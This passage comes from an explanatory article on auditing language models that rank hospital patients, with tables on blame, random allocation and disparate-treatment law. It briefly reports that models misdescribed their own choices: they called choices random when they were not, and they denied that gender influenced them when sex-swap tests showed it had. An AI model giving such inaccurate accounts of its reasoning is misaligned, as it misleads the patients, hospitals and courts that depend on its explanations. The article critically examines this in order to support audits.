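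This is a practical problem for a hospital that has to make reasonable efforts to find discrimination in its tools. Its real notes may omit a patient's ethnicity but include a name, a language or a family history, and a model can also infer identity from the way a patient writes. Replacing labels with names made no detectable difference in the pain audit, which suggests that the problem isn't universal. A hospital would have to test both labels and names on its own cases.

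### Blame without a penalty

Models treat fault differently from most people. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) gave 12 models cases that psychologists had already put to people. Two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has lived healthily, while patient B drank heavily, smoked or used drugs. The study also ran seven of the models with step-by-step reasoning switched on, for a total of 19 configurations.

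People and models both rated patient B responsible for the behaviour, with nearly identical average scores of 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5, but their answers differed on what should follow.

| | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the kidney to patient A | 67.6% | 9.4% | 24.7% |

Most of the models chose to decide at random. They also rated deciding by behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9. The exceptions were Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose patient A, and GPT-5.4 mini, which chose patient B about a fifth of the time.

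Hosseini and colleagues tested whether the word "randomly" caused the models' preference for choosing at random. The preference remained when they used "flip a coin" and "leave it to chance" instead. Models that blamed patient B but still chose at random mostly acknowledged the blame in their written reasoning, then set it aside for the sake of equal treatment. Models without reasoning chose patient A in 37.4 percent of cases when B had known the risk and in 12.6 percent when B could not have known it, while people's answers barely changed.

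On this evidence, most current models would give Ruth and Daniel, who crashed while texting, the same chance of the last bed if the prompt offered a lottery and the two were otherwise alike. That fits the idea that blame has no obvious limit, but conflicts with what most people in the original study wanted. A hospital that followed this advice should draw the winner itself, because the models in KillBench often described a choice as random when it wasn't.

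### Which effects would be disparate treatment?

If an American hospital uses a language model to rank patients for intensive care, the legal significance of these findings depends mostly on whether the same effect appears in the hospital's own system.

| Effect | Disparate treatment? | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model ranks nationalities in a forced choice | Not by itself | An audit of the hospital's own cases |
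| Changing "woman" to "man" moves patients up | Arguably yes | Repeated runs with only that word changed |
| The model infers ethnicity and ranks a group lower | Harder to establish without a stated label | Runs with different names, and records of what staff intended |
| Homelessness lowers a patient's urgency | No, because federal law doesn't protect it | Results by race or disability, for an impact claim |
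| Psychiatric history lowers urgency for no medical reason | Possibly, as disability discrimination | Doctors' evidence that it was medically irrelevant |
| The model draws lots between equally ill patients | No | Proof that the draw was random |

In the second row, a patient would still face the unsettled question of whether an American hospital intends a difference it didn't know its model made. An audit could at least show that the difference exists.

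If a language model gives the last bed to a man instead of a woman, experts can run her case 1,000 times as it was and 1,000 times with her sex changed. In an invented example, she gets the bed 400 times as a woman and 460 times as a man. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 such tests, so the model very probably treats women worse in cases like hers.

It is much harder to show that she lost this bed because of her sex. She lost 600 times as a woman, but would also have lost 540 times as a man, which suggests that her sex changed the result in about 60 of the 600 losses, or 10 percent. That could support an order to stop using the model, but it is weak evidence for compensation. If the hospital had set the model to always give the same answer to the same input, a single run with her sex changed could come close to showing whether she lost the bed because of it.

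The model's own explanation would add little, since the models that Liu and colleagues tested often denied that gender had influenced them, even when the gender swap showed that it had. Published audits would help only if they covered the same model, prompt and settings. In Britain, the experts' results might be enough to make the hospital prove that sex was not the reason for the ranking.

All of this depends on the hospital having kept the exact prompt, the patient notes, the model version and the settings. Companies can change the models they host without notice, so the version that ranked the patient may no longer exist by the time a case reaches court.
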